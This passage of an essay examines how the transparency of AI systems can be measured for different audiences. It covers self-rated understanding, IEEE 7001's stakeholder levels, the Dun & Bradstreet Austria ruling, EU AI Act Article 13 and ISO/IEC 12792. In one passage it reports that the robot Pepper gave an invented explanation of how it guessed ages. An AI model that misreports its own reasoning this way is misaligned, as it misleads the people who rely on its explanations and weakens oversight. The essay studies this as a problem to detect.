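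People who rate their own understanding may also be accurately answering a different question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know what to press, not how radio waves carry sound. If people rate how well they can use a thing, a high rating may be correct, and a later drop may only mean that they have realised the question was about its mechanism. This objection applies less to Chromik and colleagues, who explained what the levels of their scale meant before anyone used it.

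Some people may be better judges of their own understanding than others. Shymanski and colleagues point to evidence that ratings from experts in the subject are more informative. But Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how wifi works.

These are good reasons not to treat a low test score as proof that someone understands nothing, but they don't make a high self-rating proof of understanding. If an applicant's rating reflects some other kind of understanding, such as knowing how to challenge a refusal, she can still be wrong about it, and the bank can check by asking her what she would do. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 69% of the online group and 85% of the people on the call agreed that taking part had helped them judge how well they understood the model. Their final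 ratings were probably more accurate than their first ones, but the researchers already had their test scores by then.

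## Whether something that depends on its audience can be measured

The results of tests of understanding vary with the people tested and the questions used. Some authors conclude that nobody can measure how well people understand a model, and that evaluators should check only what its maker has released. Rozario and Čevora reason this way when they call interpretability "highly subjective".

### From "it varies" to "nobody can measure it"

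A quantity can vary with circumstances and still have an objective value, so the fact that transparency depends on its audience doesn't show that it can't be measured. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at roughly 70°C on the summit of Everest, so chemists state the pressure along with the temperature. Researchers can likewise state who took a test and under what conditions. If 80% of refused applicants can say why the bank refused them, that figure is as objective as a boiling point, even though the figure for auditors would be different.

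*Know Your Model (KYM)* (2021) draws a more modest conclusion from the same observation, which is that measurement is complicated because the explanation people need, and therefore the metric, depends on who they are. The complication is serious. A chemist can calculate a boiling point from the pressure, which is a single number. But readers of a bank's letter differ in schooling, language, patience and purpose, and the bank has no formula for predicting how auditors will do on a test from how applicants did, so each audience needs its own test.

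Researchers often avoid that expense by using a proxy. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) calls comprehensibility "very hard to measure" and suggests counting the nonzero weights in a linear model or the rules in a tree, since people can usually take in about seven pieces of information at once. These counts describe the model's structure, and in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, a similar count predicted people's accuracy for only one of three types of model.

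*Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (2021) pays more attention to the audience. It proposes computed measures of transparency for written descriptions of language software, and checks them against experts' ratings of how well each description explains what the system does, how it works and what data it uses. A measure could match the experts' ratings perfectly and still be poor at predicting what the public can understand.

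### A standard with five audiences

In 2021 the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 7001, a standard that sets out "specific, measurable levels of transparency", according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Winfield and colleagues, who describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*, believe it was the first attempt at a standard on transparency. They admit that the task can look impossible, because transparency is not a single physical property like energy consumption. The standard instead sets thresholds based on differences in what designers build into a system, which can determine whether investigators are able to discover nothing at all or a detailed timeline of events after an accident.

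"IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency" defines transparency as a transfer of information to a stakeholder from a system or its designers. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". This last condition makes transparency depend on the audience. A page of accurate but unlabelled weights would fail it for most loan applicants, though it might pass for an engineer.

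The standard distinguishes five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5, for the most that designers can achieve. An assessor takes the requirement for each level and decides whether the system demonstrably meets it, with no marks for coming close. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would offer. It made the higher levels harder on purpose, and some depended on research that was still under way. The draft levels for robots, in abridged form, include these:

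| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different situations | A recorder that can play back what happened around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive guide or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, users' commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
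| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log as well |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has what the lower levels require. A designer may give end users the interactive guide without the manual, because the levels for end users are not cumulative.

The standard also covers software, including systems that recommend loans. If the bank adapted the robot levels and counted applicants as users, it could meet level 4 with a web page where applicants change a figure and see the model's resulting output. A time-stamped log of inputs and outputs would help investigators find the clerk who typed 3,000 instead of 30,000.

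Winfield and colleagues assess the transparency of RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot and an internet connection. An earlier study of its ethical risks found that the bear kept no record of events, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that its makers have since added a recorder. In a second example, a fictional company called nextVac decides in advance which levels of transparency its new robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes must reach.

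| Group | RoboTED's level | Evidence for RoboTED | Level nextVac requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | A manual for parents on use and risks, and an interactive online guide for parents and children | 1, 2 |
| General public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up | 1, 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy safety certificate, and descriptions of the system and how its makers validated it | 3 |
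| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can consult | 4 |

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that calling a system only "compliant" would be misleading, and they want assessors to describe the result for each group.

### Features and understanding

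RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it has a manual and an online guide. Its makers listed the risk that a child might come to believe the bear cares for them, and the manual explains this risk to parents. But the assessment doesn't involve asking any parent or child what they believe, so RoboTED would get the same result even if every child who owned one thought it loved them. Although the definition requires information that is meaningful to the stakeholder, the test for each level establishes only that a feature is present.

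Honesty is difficult to check in the same way. In the experiment by Hein and colleagues, the robot Pepper gave an invented explanation of how it had guessed people's ages. Pepper could answer questions about what it had just done, as level 3 requires, and only the word "honest" in the definition would exclude it from that level. An assessor can quickly confirm that a robot answers questions about its behaviour, but to find out whether the answers are true, she has to compare them with what happened inside the robot. In 2021, functions of this kind were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models can now answer such questions fluently, which makes the function much easier to add, but it is still hard to guarantee that the answers are true.

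The working group debated whether designers should provide a plain log or an explanation, since an explanation interprets events and may introduce errors. Winfield and colleagues also cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. A test that checks only whether an explanation is present would raise a robot's level even if the explanation had this effect.

Checking for features still has advantages. Two assessors will probably agree on whether a robot keeps a log, designers know what they have to build, and a log has to exist before an investigator can learn from it. The levels reasonably measure what designers have provided for each audience, so they are closer to the disclosure view than the standard's definition suggests.

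### Why five scores do not make one

Buyers and regulators may want a single figure for each system. Suppose an assessor scores two loan systems from 0 to 5. System A scores 5 for engineers and 1 for users, and system B scores 2 for engineers and 4 for users. If users get a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and engineers get the rest, the averages are:

A: 5(1 − w) + 1w = 5 − 4w

B: 2(1 − w) + 4w = 2 + 2w

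Both systems average 3 when w is 0.5. A ranks higher at lower values of w, and B at higher values. A regulator who cares mostly about borrowers might set w at 0.8, which gives A 1.8 and B 3.6. Engineers who have to repair the system might set it at 0.2, which gives A 4.2 and B 2.4. The regulator and the engineers could agree on every fact about both systems and still rank them differently.

Averaging is doubtful even when everyone agrees on w, because the levels are only ranks. Level 4 is higher than level 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as transparent, or that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Any set of numbers that rises in the same order would describe the levels equally well. Suppose someone thinks level 5 is a great advance and counts it as 10, but keeps the other numbers. With w at 0.6, B leads by 3.2 to 2.6 on the original numbers, while A leads by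 4.6 to 3.2 on the new ones, although the systems and the weights are the same.

People can still compare some systems without averaging. The hospital cleaner, if nextVac builds it as specified, would rank above RoboTED whatever the weights, because it would score the same for users and higher for the other four groups. A regulator could also set a minimum level for each group. If it required at least level 2 for both engineers and users, B would pass and A would fail, however the levels were numbered.

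Somebody still has to choose the minimums. Winfield and colleagues suggest basing them on the harm a system could do, so most safety-critical systems would have to reach higher levels than others. They also see value in making designers justify leaving a level out. For example, nextVac decided against functions that answer users' questions because its cleaner would have only a few behaviours and could signal them with lights and sounds.

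### Whether an algorithm is an explanation

EU law has had to settle how much information is enough for one audience, people whom an automated system has turned down. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, the opposite of the result behind the refusal.

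An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but the company gave CK nothing more. She went to a court in Vienna to enforce the decision, and that court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert also included a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the other information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

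The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A company can't meet this requirement just by handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step in detail. It also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result.

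The information is meant to help people use their right under the GDPR to contest automated decisions, and the Court held that they can't use it fully unless they first understand the reasons for the decision. A company could therefore publish its entire algorithm and still not meet the requirement. A sentence telling the bank's applicant that she needed 5 and would have scored 7 without the missed payment would probably count for more than the formula. The ruling leaves open whether a formula as short as the bank's is "complex".

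The ruling also allows different audiences to see different things. If a company argues that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A judge may therefore read the algorithm itself while the customer reads a description of it.

The Court required explanations to be understandable, but it did not require anyone to test whether CK, or people like her, understood them. Judges have to assess the text themselves. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) similarly asked experts whether explanations of credit decisions would let the person affected understand and contest the decisions. According to one explanation, a computer program had put an applicant in the "bad credit class" partly because the value for "checking_account" was at most 0.16. A value above 0.50 would have put the applicant in the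 "good credit class". This explanation has the form the Court suggested, but an applicant can't act on it without knowing what 0.50 stands for.

Experts should notice a fault as obvious as that, but other faults are harder to spot by reading. In John-Mathews's experiment, people who saw what would have changed a loan decision became worse at predicting other decisions, although they felt better able to predict them.

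Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) report in *Get Your Act Together* an older worry about rights to explanation, that companies might get away with poor automated decisions by attaching some explanation to them, even one that people can't use to challenge the outcome. The Court's emphasis on contesting decisions partly addresses this. Courts could address it better if they also had evidence of what readers can do with an explanation.

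### Transparent to the organisation that uses the system

Article 13 of the EU AI Act has a different audience, the "deployers", which are the organisations that use an AI system. It requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. If the bank bought its loan model from a software company, Article 13 would be meant to help the bank rather than the applicant. The instructions for use must be "comprehensible to deployers". According to a summary on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they should cover the system's purpose, accuracy, risks, human oversight, maintenance and logging.

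Article 13 does not apply yet. It was due to cover credit assessment from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed this. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit assessment according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

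The delay was partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. Gyevnar and colleagues had criticised the draft Act for giving little guidance on how to certify transparency. They think lawyers and computer scientists often misunderstand each other because researchers in explainable AI treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while the law treats it as a quality of the interactions between a system, its users, its owners and society. They also argue that measures should suit the audience, giving more weight to intelligibility for novices and to correctness for the companies that build the systems.

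Article 13 requires that deployers be able to understand the model's output. If no loan officer could make sense of it, the software company would fail this requirement, however much it had disclosed. But neither of these two requirements obliges anyone to test the instructions on loan officers. Unless the coming standards require such tests, companies may be able to rely on documents alone.

### A list of information for different readers

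ISO/IEC 12792, which came out in November 2025, is a list of information that organisations can disclose about AI systems. Under the standard, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) adopts for Europe without changes, a system is transparent if relevant stakeholders can get appropriate information about it. The items fall into four groups:

- the context, such as labour practices and effects on the environment
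- the system as a whole, such as what people should and shouldn't use it for
- the models inside the system, such as the algorithm and how its developers built it
- the datasets, such as where the data came from and what biases they contain

The standard relates these items to what different people are trying to do. A customer may want to know whether a system suits her situation, while an auditor may want to know whether it meets certain requirements. The documentation is also modular. If the bank built a general-purpose language model into its loan system, it could refer readers to the developer's documentation for the model and write its own for the rest.

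Organisations can't use the standard's list as a scale, because not every item applies to every system. They may also leave items out to protect privacy, respect a contract or keep code secret, and may weigh a disclosure's drawbacks against its benefits. Two banks could both follow the standard and disclose quite different things, so counting the items they disclosed would not show which was more transparent. The Foundation Model Transparency Index can add up its points because it scores every company on the same 100 indicators.

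The standard is a guide to disclosure that starts from readers' needs, and it concerns whether information is available to the right people. Those people can still receive it in a form that doesn't suit them. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* recommends adapting the form to the audience as well, for instance by giving doctors a heat map of the blood values that most affected a diagnosis.

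| | Audience | What it calls for | What someone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Five groups | Honest information that is meaningful to each group | Whether certain features and documents exist |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | People affected by an automated decision | An explanation they can understand and use to contest the decision | Whether a court or regulator finds the explanation intelligible |
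| Article 13 | Deployers | Output that they can interpret, and comprehensible instructions | The system's design and its instructions |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Various stakeholders | Appropriate information | Which items are available, and to whom |

None of the four treats transparency as a perception. A company can't comply by showing that its users feel well informed.

### What a test of understanding would need

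In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues distinguish several things researchers can measure, including the quality of an explanation, users' satisfaction with it, their understanding of the system, and how well people and the system perform together. To find out whether the bank's letters make its model transparent to applicants, a regulator would have to measure how well applicants understand the model.

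The regulator would first have to define the audience. It might randomly sample adults whom the bank had refused in the past year, since students or online volunteers could do much better or worse. Everyone would read about the same imaginary applicant, so that each question had one right answer.

Choosing the questions is harder. Brännström and colleagues define a system's transparency to a stakeholder as the degree to which that person's legitimate questions are "answerable from its structure". They trace what information people in each role can reach, including when one organisation supplies the AI and another uses it. Tracing this shows whether an applicant could get an answer, and a test could then show whether she does. Someone has to decide which questions are legitimate, but that decision is at least explicit.

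*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) describes tests that quiz people about a model's errors, its predictions and its decision boundaries, the points at which its answer changes. For the bank, researchers could ask participants why it refused this applicant, whether one more year in her job would have been enough, and whether any of the information about her is wrong. For the last question, some participants would get a letter with a planted mistake, such as an income of 3,000 instead of 30,000. This question is worth including because, in the apartment experiments, people who saw how a model worked were sometimes slower to notice when it failed.

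The test should also match the conditions in which people really read the bank's letters, perhaps ten minutes at home with nobody to ask. It also needs a comparison, such as the one suggested in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, where people do a task with and without an explanation to see whether it makes them better or faster. Here, half of the participants would get the bank's letter and half a bare refusal. The second group's results would show how much people can guess without the letter. The regulator should set the pass mark before it sees any results.

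Suppose 200 people take part, and 82 of the 100 with the letter answer everything correctly, compared with 30 of the 100 without it. The margin of error on the 82% is about 8 percentage points either way. The result describes the model and the letter together, as read by this audience. A clearer letter could raise it without any change to the formula. The figure is still a measurement in the ordinary sense, because it has a stated meaning and a known margin of error, and another team could repeat the test.

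An average can also hide differences within a single audience. Suppose 20 of the 100 people who got the letter mainly speak another language. If 8 of them and 74 of the other 80 pass, the total is still 82, but the pass rate is 40% in one group and over 92% in the other. The regulator could report the groups separately, but with only 20 people in the smaller group, its margin of error grows to about 21 points. Reporting results for narrower audiences makes them more relevant to each reader but requires larger samples.

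Banks would also learn to write for the test. If they knew the questions in advance, they could put only the answers in the letter. A regulator could write new questions every year, as exam boards do to deal with the same problem.

Transparency is harder to test for purposes that nobody has thought of. Winfield and colleagues report that the working group sometimes could not foresee what people would want transparency for, and so struggled to decide what to require. With accidents, for instance, engineers could stage a few with known causes and see whether investigators can find those causes from a robot's log. For accidents that nobody has imagined, the best available check may be whether the robot keeps a detailed log.
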